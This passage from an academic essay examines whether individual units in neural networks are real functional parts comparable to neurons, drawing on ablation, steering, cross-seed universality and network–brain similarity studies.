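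Drayson does not raise this objection, and Hacking was writing about electrons. It arises when one applies Hacking's criterion to networks, though ordinary objects present a similar difficulty. Anyone who pushes a table also pushes its left two-thirds, but nobody concludes that the left two-thirds is one of the table's basic parts. Pushing shows that something is there, but not where one part ends and the next begins. Nobody doubted that units exist, only that they are the network's basic functional parts, and manipulating them does not help settle that if everything in the layer can be manipulated.

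The best answer is probably to require researchers to predict what an intervention will change and what it will leave alone. Changing the unit should then match those predictions better than changing arbitrary directions by a similar amount. According to Drayson, Rosa Cao sets a similar requirement for neural representations, that changes in the manipulated property match the changes in content that appear in behaviour. If a unit represents dogs, raising its activation slightly should make the network slightly more likely to answer "dog", raising it further should have a larger effect, and the network should recognise bicycles as well as before.

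This answer lacks Hacking's independence from theory, because predicting the effect of changing a unit requires a hypothesis about what the unit does. The loss is small here, since the experiment can still show that the hypothesis is wrong.

### Silencing units that respond to one class

In 2018 a well-known experiment suggested that the units with the clearest responses were not the important ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied a small network that reads handwritten digits and two convolutional networks that classify photographs. For each unit they calculated an index adapted from neuroscience:

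selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most, and m₂ is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.3 on everything else scores 0.5, and a unit active only for cats scores 1. Morcos and colleagues then silenced each unit and measured how much worse the network performed. In the convolutional networks, they silenced the unit together with its copies across the image.

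Selective units mattered no more than the others. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from silencing it was 0.095. In one of the photograph networks it was −0.428, so silencing the more selective units tended to do less harm, though nearly all of this effect came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that concentrating on selective units, or on the inputs that excite a unit most, may mislead researchers. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A curve detector responds to curves in photographs of many classes, so it would score low on their index however well it detected curves.

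Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that silencing one unit hardly affects overall accuracy, but found that it can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Silencing that unit reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Such losses barely affect the overall figure because a 23-point fall in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

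Looking for the worst-affected of 365 classes will turn up some large losses by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class, so it is important to compare units with arbitrary directions. Zhou and colleagues did this by rotating a layer's axes at random, silencing one of the new axes, and rotating back. Silencing a unit usually did more damage to particular classes than silencing a random direction, although the difference in overall accuracy was tiny. This is good evidence that units are better candidates for functional parts than most directions are, but directions chosen for a reason might be better candidates than units.

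Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's responses, which class's accuracy would fall most when they silenced the unit. On units from two networks that the classifier had not seen, it was right about 38% of the time, compared with about 0.3% for random guesses among 365 classes. Knowing what a unit responds to therefore gives a researcher some information about what the network uses it for, but most of the classifier's predictions were wrong.

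Other studies gave conflicting results. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites one that replicated Morcos and colleagues' finding, and others in which silencing units selective for line orientation or linguistic features did more harm than silencing less selective ones. It notes that in Zhou and colleagues' experiments the class that lost accuracy was not always the one the unit preferred. It also points out that silencing a unit shows whether a trained network relies on it, but not whether a network needs to learn such a unit to perform well. Researchers can answer the second question only by changing the training, as in the experiments that discouraged units from specialising.

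### Backups and compensation

Silencing a unit can have no effect even when the unit is doing all of the work. Suppose that a network's output is

y = max(h₁, h₂)

and that both units have an activation of 1. The output is 1. If a researcher silences h₁, the output is still 1 because of h₂, and if the researcher silences h₂, it is still 1 because of h₁. Silencing both gives 0. Someone who tested the units one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although nothing else contributes to the output. Stimulation would give a different answer, since raising h₁ to 2 raises the output to 2.

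A network can also compensate for damage as it happens. Suppose instead that

h₂ = f(1 − h₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

where f is the rectifier. When h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and the output is 1. If a researcher silences h₁, h₂ rises to 1 and the output stays the same. The two networks give the same results in every silencing experiment:

| Units silenced | Output with two active copies | Output with a backup |
|---|---|---|
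| None | 1 | 1 |
| h₁ | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Yet they work differently. In one, h₂ is active all along, while in the other it becomes active only after the damage. A researcher can tell them apart by recording h₂ while silencing h₁.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) attributes conflicting results from real experiments to redundancy. Silencing units one at a time suggested that selective units were no more important than others, and perhaps less, while silencing many together suggested that selectivity helps slightly.

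Morcos and colleagues found signs of redundancy in networks trained with dropout, a method that silences a random share of the units (here 10%, 20% or 30%) at each step of training. The trained networks lost little accuracy until the researchers silenced a larger share than had been silenced in training. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated much faster than networks trained on correct labels. The researchers suggest that a memorising network can withstand dropout during training by copying information into just enough other directions.

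Silencing units in groups could reveal which ones back each other up, but there are too many groups to try. The 98,304 MLP units in GPT2-medium form about 4.8 billion pairs, and a backup might involve three units or thirty. Researchers therefore have to guess which units to silence together, perhaps by looking for similar responses. This could miss a backup that becomes active only when other units are silenced, because it would not show up in recordings of the intact network.

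Some evidence suggests that networks also compensate during training. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to one layer, silencing single units in that layer did less damage to particular classes, but silencing units in the layer below did more. A trained network with fixed weights cannot relearn in this way, but it can still compensate through units like h₂, or through the step that rescales the residual stream in many language models. If that step scales every list of numbers to a length of 1, the list (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If silencing a unit removes the 3, the list becomes (0, 4), which rescales to (0, 1). The second number rises from 0.8 to 1 without any learning, so the output may change less than the unit's own contribution would suggest, or change in a different way.

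### Units for particular people and places

The strongest recent claims about single units concern language models. In neuroscience, a "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron dedicated to one person or thing. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for such units for 200 well-known people, places and other entities, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model.

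They gave the model phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP unit at the last token of the name. They measured each activation relative to the unit's usual range on 399 general phrases, and ranked the units by

S = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation)

A unit that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one that averages 12 with a standard deviation of 6 scores 24. The top unit therefore responds both strongly and consistently to the name. For 99% of the names, the top unit was in the first six of the model's 28 layers.

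Yona and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these units. They multiplied the activation of the top unit for Barack Obama by numbers down to −3 and measured how well the model recalled facts about him. On a scale where 1 is normal recall, recall about Obama fell to 0.123 at −3, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 units, 131 passed a similar test, which required a substantial loss of recall specific to the entity without general damage to the model.

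They call this ablation and take it as evidence that the model needs the unit. But multiplying an activation by −3 does more than silence the unit, because it makes the unit subtract three times what it would normally have added. Silencing h₁ had no effect in the example with two active copies, but a large enough push in the wrong direction could spoil the output of almost any network. The result shows that the unit can interfere with recall about Obama in particular. Setting the unit's activation to zero or to an ordinary value would better test whether the model needs it.

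In the other experiment, they replaced the name in a question with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the activity at X to an average over many entities, then activated the top unit for the missing name. With the name present, the model had correctly answered 109 of 262 questions about the 131 entities, meaning that the first token of a right answer was among its five most likely predictions. On those 109, it was right 63.3% of the time when they activated the matching unit, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's unit and 1.8% when they activated none. Activating several units hardly helped, with 42 of 79 entities passing, compared with 41 for one unit.

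This is close to the test needed to answer the objection about arbitrary directions, because the prediction was specific and units for other entities failed where the matching ones succeeded. But Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity and reported the best. They acknowledge that this may make the results look better than a fixed strength would.

Some of the units may also be less specific than the word "entity" implies. In the researchers' list, Madrid has the same top unit as the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan the same as the Empire of Japan, and Troy the same as Helen of Troy. Since the researchers recorded at the last token of each name, these units might be responding to the last word. A response to one exact spelling can't fully explain the results, because most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same unit as the correct spelling, and "Paris" led to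 the same unit in several scripts. But a unit that responded to "Madrid" in any script, for both the city and the club, would still not be specific to one entity.

The results were much weaker in models from other families, though a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions kept the same top unit for 190 of the 200 names. The table shows how many of the 200 entities passed the test with negative multipliers, and how many of those also passed when the researchers activated up to five units.

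| Model | Passed the negative-multiplier test | Also passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, the best of the other models, the negative multipliers also reduced recall about the comparison entity. The table does not show that language models in general access facts about each famous person through a single unit, though a neuroscientist reading only about Qwen2.5-7B might conclude this.

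### Steering with features

Researchers can also steer a model by pushing its activity along the direction of a feature found by a sparse autoencoder. Researchers at Anthropic treat steering as both a way to control models and a check on what a feature means. Steering bears directly on Freiesleben's second condition, that changing the part should change the concept's role in the output.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, repeated some of Anthropic's work on Llama 3.1 8B, using public autoencoders with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. A steering coefficient sets how strongly a feature steers the model, and 0 leaves the model unchanged. Steering often had the effect that the feature's label suggested. Given "My favorite drink is", the model normally continued with margaritas and mojitos, but with a coefficient of 2 on a coffee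 feature it wrote about coffee. Steering with a feature for regret and sadness made it continue cheerful openings as unhappy stories.

Other features were much less predictable:

- With a tennis feature at a coefficient of 1, the model's favourite sport changed from baseball to soccer. At 2, it changed to tennis.
- A feature labelled as concerning pigeons changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin, at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10.
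- A feature about coffee and health produced coffee at a coefficient of 5, hot tea followed by coffee at 6, and faulty grammar at 8.

Steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late layers it often had very little effect.

Ronge and colleagues say these are selected examples, so they cannot show how often steering fails. The tennis result may also come from the way words are sampled. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the program then picks one at random. Suppose the model assigns 52% to baseball, 28% to soccer, 15% to basketball and 5% to tennis, in that order, and the random number is 0.50. That number falls within the first 52%, so the program picks baseball. If steering triples the probability of tennis to 15% and reduces the others in proportion, baseball falls to about 47%, and the same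 random number picks soccer. Ronge and colleagues fixed the random seed, so something like this could have happened even if the feature did what its label suggests. Comparing the probabilities, or sampling many answers at each coefficient, would show whether steering made tennis more likely.

The example in their title, by contrast, is a feature in layer 29 that is labelled "references to coffee" but also responds to "coffin". When they steered strongly against it in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Both the feature's responses and its effects suggest that it concerns the letters "coff". Steering therefore worked as a test of the label by exposing it as a bad one. This result is not enough to conclude that the feature has no consistent role in the model.

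Ronge and colleagues also report Anthropic's finding that how strongly a feature activates is a much worse guide to the effect of removing it than an estimate based on its influence on the output. This finding affects work with recordings more generally. Ronge and colleagues argue that for AI safety, reliably predicting what happens when researchers change a feature matters more than knowing what it represents, much as regulators approve drugs on evidence of their effects without knowing every step by which the drugs work. This is reasonable if the aim is control, but anyone who wants to carry a finding over to brains still needs to know why the intervention worked.

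### Activity that would not normally occur

An intervention can also mislead by putting the network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Morcos and colleagues warn that fixing a unit at a very unlikely value would probably do drastic damage, which would reveal little about the unit's normal role. Even choosing a value for silencing a unit is difficult. They found that setting units to their average activation did more harm than setting them to zero.

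This is surprising, because the average seems the more natural choice. One possible reason is that many units are usually inactive. A unit that outputs 0 on nine inputs out of ten and 10 on the tenth has an average of 1, a value it never takes. Setting it to zero changes nothing on nine of the ten inputs, while setting it to 1 always gives the later layers a value the unit never normally outputs.

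Steering and activation experiments move units much further from their normal activity. Yona and colleagues take the difference between a unit's value for one entity and its average over entities, multiply it by a chosen strength, and add the result to the average. If the average is 1 and the value for Obama is 3, the highest strength they tried, 200, sets the unit to 401. If the model then names Obama's wife, the experiment shows that the unit can cause the model to give that answer, but perhaps not that it does so in ordinary use. The evidence for ordinary use would be more convincing if the effect appeared at ordinary values and grew steadily from there.

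A lack of damage can be equally hard to interpret. Anthropic's researchers found that coefficients between −5 and 5 hardly affected a model's score on a broad test of knowledge. Ronge and colleagues point out that these coefficients may be harmless only because they have so little effect of any kind.

### The same problems in brains

Neuroscientists who silence or stimulate neurons face all of these problems, usually in a worse form. If two groups of neurons can do the same job, destroying one may have no visible effect. An animal's brain can also relearn in the weeks after an injury, which a network with fixed weights cannot do. A lesion may cut fibres that pass through the area, so the animal can lose an ability that depended on neurons elsewhere. By contrast, a researcher who silences a unit knows exactly what they changed, and can compare the network's responses to the same input with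 and without that change.

Electrical stimulation has a problem similar to that of extreme steering. The current makes many neighbouring neurons fire together, perhaps in a pattern that never occurs when the animal sees something move. The monkeys' eye movements are still better evidence than a twitch would be, because the eyes moved in the direction that the stimulated neurons preferred, a specific effect that could be predicted from the recordings.

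Optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically chosen types of neuron on or off, avoids some of these difficulties. It spares other cell types and passing fibres, and it works so quickly that the brain has little time to relearn. Drayson thinks it is promising research for entity realists, and cites Robins's account of experiments that target the neurons thought to store a particular memory. These experiments distinguish storing the memory from retrieving it. But neurons of the same genetic type may have different functions, and light can drive them in unnatural patterns, just as current can. Optogenetics also doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. If h₁ and h₂ were neurons, a neuroscientist could switch h₁ off with light, see no change in behaviour, and still have to find h₂.

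## Whether the same units recur in other networks and in brains

A unit that responds to medical text may be an accident of one training run, in which case there is little reason to expect a similar neuron in a brain. Researchers can check by training the same kind of model again on the same text and looking for the unit. Finding it again doesn't show that brains have a similar neuron, because both runs use the same design and training text. But the test is a simple way to rule findings out, and most units in language models fail it.

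### How often units recur between training runs

Gurnee and colleagues compared five copies of GPT2-medium that differed only in their random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens of text through all five and, for each unit in one copy, searched each of the others for the unit whose activations correlated with it best. With 98,304 candidates, some will correlate fairly well by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after rotating the axes of each layer roughly at random, and calculated

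excess = average over the other copies of (best correlation with a unit − best correlation with a rotated axis)

If a unit's best matches average 0.7 and the best rotated axes average 0.15, its excess is 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a unit universal if its excess was above 0.5. Only 1,253 units, about 1.3%, qualified. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, but in GPT2-small it was 4.16%, more than three times as high, which surprised the researchers.

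Most of the universal units were easy to interpret. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, others responded to a particular letter, and another made the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. The universal units were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as expected of units that respond to a single thing. A unit with a good match in one copy usually had nearly as good a match in the others, so the matches were not just due to chance.

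The percentage depends heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on five copies of GPT-2 Small. Three quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of units had an excess above 0.4, 5.71% above 0.5, and 2.41% above 0.6. Even a universal unit may behave rather differently from its match, because if two units correlate at 0.6, one accounts for only 36% of the variation in the other.

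Nandan and colleagues also silenced all the universal units and found that the model's predictions changed substantially, whereas silencing the non-universal units changed them very little. If this is right, the predictions depend mostly on the few units that recur. This is surprising because the other units make up about 94% of the total, and silencing them all should leave none to compensate for the others. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the result.

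Some units may fail to recur because the models behave differently. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the predictions of models trained with different random seeds differed during training. The predictions first became more alike and then diverged sharply. Those of larger models later became more alike again, but those of smaller models did not. Predictions of frequent words and function words, such as "the" and "of", agreed more reliably than predictions of rarer words. If units for punctuation and grammar recurred more often than units for particular subjects, that would fit this pattern.

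Units in image networks seem to recur more often. *Convergent Learning* (2015) paired the units of two networks and found the best matches in the first and fifth convolutional layers, with worse matches in between. It suggests that two networks may use different numbers of units to cover the same part of activation space, which would leave some units without a match. Gurnee and colleagues cite work that found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several vision models. Because high-low frequency detectors recur across models, it is more reasonable to look for them in animals.

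### How researchers compare a network with a brain

Researchers who compare networks with brains have mostly used looser measures. In *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, Grujičić and Illari identify linear mapping and representational similarity analysis as the two most common measures of the last decade.

In linear mapping, researchers show the same images to a network and an animal, and then predict a neuron's response from the activations of many units:

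predicted response = β₁a₁ + β₂a₂ + … + c

They choose the weights β and the constant c using some of the images, and test the prediction on others. Grujičić and Illari describe the weighted sum as a "synthetic neuron". Here is a small example with two units:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The neuron's response equals the first unit's activation minus the second's, plus 2, so a linear mapping predicts it perfectly. Yet the neuron's correlation with the first unit is only 0.71, and with the second it is −0.71. A perfect score in linear mapping therefore shows that the layer contains the information needed to predict the neuron, but not that any single unit in the layer responds as the neuron does.

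*Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports fitting a network's features to brain recordings from people. In the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, 47 recording channels (about 41%) each responded along an axis in the space of those features. One channel's axis ran from natural to artificial objects. This axis is easy to understand, but it combines many of the network's features, so the result does not pair a neuron with a unit.

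Flexible fitting can also make it hard to tell one layer from another. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained from different random seeds. They could not identify which layers corresponded using linear mapping or another flexible measure, but they could using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a stricter measure that compares how two systems arrange the same images. The flexible measures may have done badly partly because the researchers did not test them on held-out data.

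Representational similarity analysis (RSA) requires no fitting, and researchers don't have to match individual units to neurons. They measure how different a layer's responses are to each pair of images, do the same for a brain region, and check whether the two sets of differences agree. The two sets agree well if, for example, both the layer and the brain region respond similarly to a cat and a dog but very differently to a cat and a bus.

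But this means that RSA provides almost no evidence about single units. In the two-axis example, inputs A and B gave activations of (3, 1) and (1, 3), so the Euclidean distance between them is

√((3 − 1)² + (1 − 3)²) = 2.83

On the sum and difference axes, the two inputs have the same sum and their differences are 2.83 apart, so the distance between them is still 2.83. Rotating the axes never changes Euclidean distances, so a researcher who has only the distances cannot tell whether the network uses the original axes or the new ones.

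Researchers often use one minus the correlation between two patterns as the distance instead. This distance can change when the axes rotate, because calculating a correlation involves subtracting each pattern's average across units, and that average depends on the axes. In the example, the distance falls from 2 to 0. This change results from the subtraction and doesn't indicate which axes the network uses.

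### Matching one axis at a time

Testing single axes requires a measure that lets researchers reorder the units but not mix them. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, start from one-to-one matching. For two networks with N units each, the score is

score = (1/N) × the largest possible sum of correlations between paired units

where each unit has exactly one partner. In the small example above, the neuron could do no better than 0.71 with either unit, although linear mapping gave a perfect prediction.

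One-to-one matching does not work when the networks differ in size. Pairing each unit with its best match, even if several units share that match, avoids this problem but can make unrelated networks look similar. Khosla and Williams imagine two networks of three units each that have nothing in common, and a network of six units that contains copies of all of them. Both small networks would match the large one perfectly, so someone might conclude that they resemble each other. Soft matching instead can divide a unit among several partners, but it must use every unit in each network equally. It gives each small network a score of 50% with the large one. Gurnee and colleagues pair each unit with its best match, though their comparison with rotated axes reduces the advantage of having many candidates.

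Khosla and Williams then tested whether networks share axes or only the space that the axes span. They took a layer from one image network and gradually rotated its activations towards randomly chosen axes, measuring the soft-matching score with a second network at each step. The score was highest on the original axes and fell steadily as the rotation increased, whereas rotation should have made no difference if the units' own axes were arbitrary. This happened in early and late layers, and between networks with different seeds, designs or training images.

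This is good evidence that the axes are not arbitrary, but it does not show that most units recur. Suppose that in a layer of 100 units, five have perfect matches and the other 95 correlate with their partners at 0.2, as units on random axes would. The average correlation is then 0.24, which is above chance even though 95 units have no real counterpart. Image networks could therefore share axes and still have only a small proportion of universal units, as GPT-2 does.

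Khosla and Williams also compared four image networks, all trained to recognise objects, with fMRI recordings of four people looking at 1,000 photographs. They examined three pathways in the visual system: the ventral stream, which helps people recognise objects, and the dorsal and lateral streams, which researchers associate with guiding actions and perceiving other people. Linear mapping gave similar scores to the combinations of network and pathway. With soft matching, the networks fitted the ventral stream best, and convolutional networks fitted it better than transformers did.

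They count these results in favour of soft matching because the results agree with what neuroscientists expected. This is reasonable up to a point, but a measure chosen because it confirms expectations is weaker evidence for them. A more basic limit is that fMRI records from voxels, small blocks of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. A unit that matches a voxel therefore matches many neurons together, which may happen because cortical neurons with similar responses often lie close to each other.

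Using several types of neural data, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) later reported in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* that axes match between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between networks and the brain systems for the same sense. They also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring than others would. Their conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so it supports the claim that axes match more than chance would predict, but doesn't show how many units have a counterpart in the brain.

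Networks might share axes because some axes make a task easier. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 image networks while pushing one layer of each towards or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer, the networks that moved towards the reference classified images more accurately (p < 10⁻⁴ each), and the gap was larger for deeper layers. The researchers suggest that the nonlinearity, which acts on each unit separately, favours certain axes, and that the firing thresholds of neurons may do the same in brains.

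The explanation is plausible, since a rectifier's effect depends on the choice of axes. But the experiment may not isolate the effect of the axes. Srivastava and colleagues measured alignment with soft matching, which is also sensitive to what the layer represents as a whole, so pushing a network away from the reference may have removed useful information as well as changed the axes. A p-value also doesn't measure how large the difference in accuracy was. A better test would be to train networks to keep the same distances between images while changing only the axes.

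These experiments strengthen the case for studying units, because they show that different networks partly share their units' axes. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with random directions had already favoured units, but only within single networks. Agreement across networks suggests that something about the task or the nonlinearity favours these axes. Neither result shows that a given unit corresponds to a neuron.

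### When networks share features but not units

Two networks could represent exactly the same features and still have few units in common. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows how superposition can cause this. Suppose one network's units respond to features 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on, while another's respond to features 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and so on. If the features vary independently and each unit weights its two features equally, the best-matching units correlate at 0.5. If one network has a unit for each feature and the other mixes three features equally in every unit, the best correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58.

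By Gurnee and colleagues' threshold, most of these units would not count as universal, even though both networks contain every feature. To test whether this happens, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to represent 64 artificial features with 8, 16 or 32 units. When the two networks in a pair were trained from different seeds, they combined their shared features differently, and almost every unit's best match scored below 0.5.

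Longon and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the latents instead of the units. The soft-matching score rose sharply for networks with 16 or 32 units, approaching 1 for those with 32. It fell for networks with eight units, perhaps because the two networks had learned to represent few of the same features. Longon and colleagues also report that linear predictions of fMRI responses improved when they used latents from image networks instead of units.

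The artificial data were sparse by design, which suited an autoencoder that looks for sparse features. Paulo and Belrose found that in real language models, autoencoders trained from different seeds share fewer than half of their latents. Still, the experiment shows that networks can have much in common even when few of their units are universal. It also makes units less promising to match with neurons, because a finding about a feature could hold in two networks when no finding about a unit does.

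A single neuron might then correspond to a direction that involves many units. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports something similar in V4, an intermediate area of the visual cortex, where many neurons responded along an axis from the images that activated them most to those that activated them least. The study contrasts these single-neuron axes with axes in DINO, an image network, which belong to whole populations of units. Researchers found the two kinds of axis using different methods, which may partly explain the contrast.

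### Whether the choice of measure decides the result

Grujičić and Illari object that different measures give conflicting results about which networks resemble the brain. RSA alone has several versions, including Euclidean distance, correlation and the cosine of the angle between two patterns. Each version gives weight to different properties of the activity, but researchers rarely give a theoretical reason for choosing one. With linear mapping, the worry is that the network may not use the information in a synthetic neuron to recognise objects.

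Grujičić and Illari point out that two studies that went beyond correlation disagree. Bashivan and colleagues designed images to drive neurons in V4 and relied on the usual pairing of early layers with early visual areas and late layers with late ones. Sexton and Love fed brain activity into a network and found that activity from every area worked best in a late layer. Grujičić and Illari think such conflicts are possible because nobody designs the layers to stand for particular brain areas, so the pairing depends on the measure. They suggest building a hypothesis about the pairing into the network from the start.

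Bowers and colleagues (2022) criticised comparisons based on RSA and linear mapping, and proposed using psychological evidence to choose between models. For example, if every dog in a set of photographs is on grass and every boat is on water, a system that responds to object shape and one that responds only to background colour would both put the dogs close together and far from the boats. RSA would give the two systems a high score, although they work differently. They would respond differently to a photograph of a dog in a boat, and psychologists routinely design stimuli to reveal such differences. Grujičić and Illari reply that Bowers and colleagues overlook the two studies that used interventions, which offer another way to choose between models.

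A measure of similarity between networks and brains can mislead even when the photographs are well chosen. *Representation Biases* describes networks that represent some features much more strongly than others because of how training works. If one feature changes a layer's activity by 10 and another changes it by 1, the first will dominate the distances between images. A network that needs both features equally could then appear to match a brain region that represents only the stronger one.

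Some researchers have responded by testing the measures on cases where they know the answer. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, sorted 35 image networks into families by design and training method, and asked how well each measure separated the families. They used

d′ = (average similarity within families − average similarity between families) / typical spread

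The separation between families, d′, is the difference between the average similarity within families and the average between them, divided by the spread. If similarities average 0.8 within families and 0.5 between them, with a spread of 0.1, d′ is 3. RSA scored 3.95, CKA 3.91 and soft matching 3.59, while linear mapping separated the families less well. In fMRI recordings, the stricter measures were also better at telling visual regions apart while matching the same region across people.

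These results support the complaint that linear mapping is too permissive, but they do not show that matching single units is best, since RSA scored highest. Separating families of networks also does not show which family works most like a brain, because a measure could distinguish convolutional networks from transformers by some side effect of their design that has nothing to do with how either recognises objects.

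In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that a good linear match between units and neurons is already hard to achieve, because both respond to images in complicated, nonlinear ways, and two arbitrary sets of such responses would almost never match. They also cite the finding that networks that perform better tend to predict brain activity better. But they acknowledge that untrained networks often predict it well above chance too, so some of the match comes from the network's design rather than from what it has learned.

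Their main argument is mathematical and develops Cao and Yamins's idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so systems that solve them are more likely to be alike. It assumes two networks whose units use rectifiers, with a linear mapping that relates them exactly at two successive layers. A rectifier's output stays at 0 until its input rises above 0 and then climbs, which puts a bend in its response. A linear mapping can stretch or combine responses, but it cannot remove a bend or move it to other inputs. The second network must therefore have a unit whose response bends for the same inputs, so the two networks' axes must match.

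Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under these conditions,

share of matching axes ≥ m / d

Here d is the number of units in the layer, and m is the smallest number of units a network of that design needs to solve the task, counting only units whose nonlinearity makes a difference. In a layer of 1,000 units, at least 60% of the axes must match if the task needs 600 units, but at least 2% if it needs only 20. A second set of theorems shows that, for minimal networks on hard tasks, a linear match at the final layer implies matches in the earlier layers. The researchers conclude that the choice of measure matters little when the task is hard enough.

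This answers Grujičić and Illari only if the conditions hold. Real networks never match exactly, although Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions of their theorems that allow for small errors. The low share of universal units in GPT-2 does not contradict the theorems, which mainly concern other activation functions, but it suggests the GPT-2 models are far from the ideal case. They may have many spare units, or the copies may not be close enough to a linear match. Applying the result to brains requires a further step, because a neuron's dendrites transform its inputs before the cell combines them, and a brain is unlikely to solve a task with the fewest possible neurons.

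Yamins and Nayebi also describe a standard for such comparisons, the NeuroAI Turing Test, under which a network should resemble a brain as closely as one individual's brain resembles another's. This is close to Cao and Yamins's proposal for matching networks to brains, and it could apply to single units too. For that, researchers would have to record enough single neurons in several animals to count the matches, using the same threshold as for networks.

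## Experiments that carry findings between networks and brains

A similarity score describes responses that researchers have already recorded. A few experiments go further by using a network to predict something new about a brain, or a theory of the brain to predict something new about a network, and then testing the prediction.

### Images designed to drive neurons in V4

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, used a network to design images that would change the activity of chosen sites in macaque V4, an intermediate visual area. According to Grujičić and Illari, Bashivan and colleagues wanted to answer two complaints about networks as models of vision: that people struggle to understand what the networks compute, and that researchers had tested them only on images much like those used in training.

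The researchers recorded from 107 sites through electrodes implanted in the monkeys' V4. Some sites picked up a single neuron and others several neurons at once. The researchers fitted a linear mapping that predicted each site's response from the network's activations. They then synthesised images that the mapping predicted would produce the responses they wanted, much as interpretability researchers synthesise images for a unit in a network. They showed these images to the monkeys and recorded the responses.

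This is a harder test than predicting responses to more photographs of the usual kind. In the earlier example of a linear mapping, the neuron's response equalled the first unit's activation minus the second's, plus 2, and its largest response to any of the four inputs was 4. The mapping predicts a response of 7 to an image designed to give activations of (5, 0). A neuron whose response cannot exceed 4 would have given the same responses to the original four inputs, but the new image would reveal the difference because the neuron would respond with 4 instead of 7.

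Bashivan and colleagues tried to drive a site's activity beyond the highest level it had reached on a set of natural images. They also tried to drive one site while keeping the rest of a group of 5 to 40 sites at their baseline. The images pushed the chosen sites beyond naturally occurring levels. Control over individual sites was "not yet perfect", but the researchers describe it as unprecedented. It extended to sites that respond to overlapping parts of the visual field, which are hard to control separately because the same patch of the image affects both. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, later tried to control neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex by altering what the animals would naturally see.

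Access to the network's units helped Bashivan and colleagues design the images by letting them calculate how changing an image would affect the predicted response. But they needed electrode recordings to show that the predictions hold in V4. Each prediction combined the activations of many units, so the experiment didn't transfer a finding about any single unit.

### Brain activity inside a network

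Sexton and Love (2022) worked in the opposite direction. They objected that a correlation measures the variation two systems share, whether or not either system uses it. Suppose 90% of the variation in a brain area's activity reflects edges and 10% reflects the kind of object in view. A network layer that responds to edges will match this area well, even if the network's final answer depends mostly on the kind of object.

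In one experiment, researchers fitted a linear mapping from recordings of a brain area to the activations of a network layer. They then replaced the layer's own activity with the translated recordings and ran the remaining layers. If the network still classifies the object correctly, the recordings must contain information that the later layers can use.

Because recordings from every area worked best in late layers, Sexton and Love concluded that the whole ventral stream carries information about what kind of object is in view, even in areas where most of the variation in activity reflects simpler properties of the image. Further analyses favoured the explanation that later areas, such as the inferior temporal cortex, send this information back to earlier ones, such as V4.

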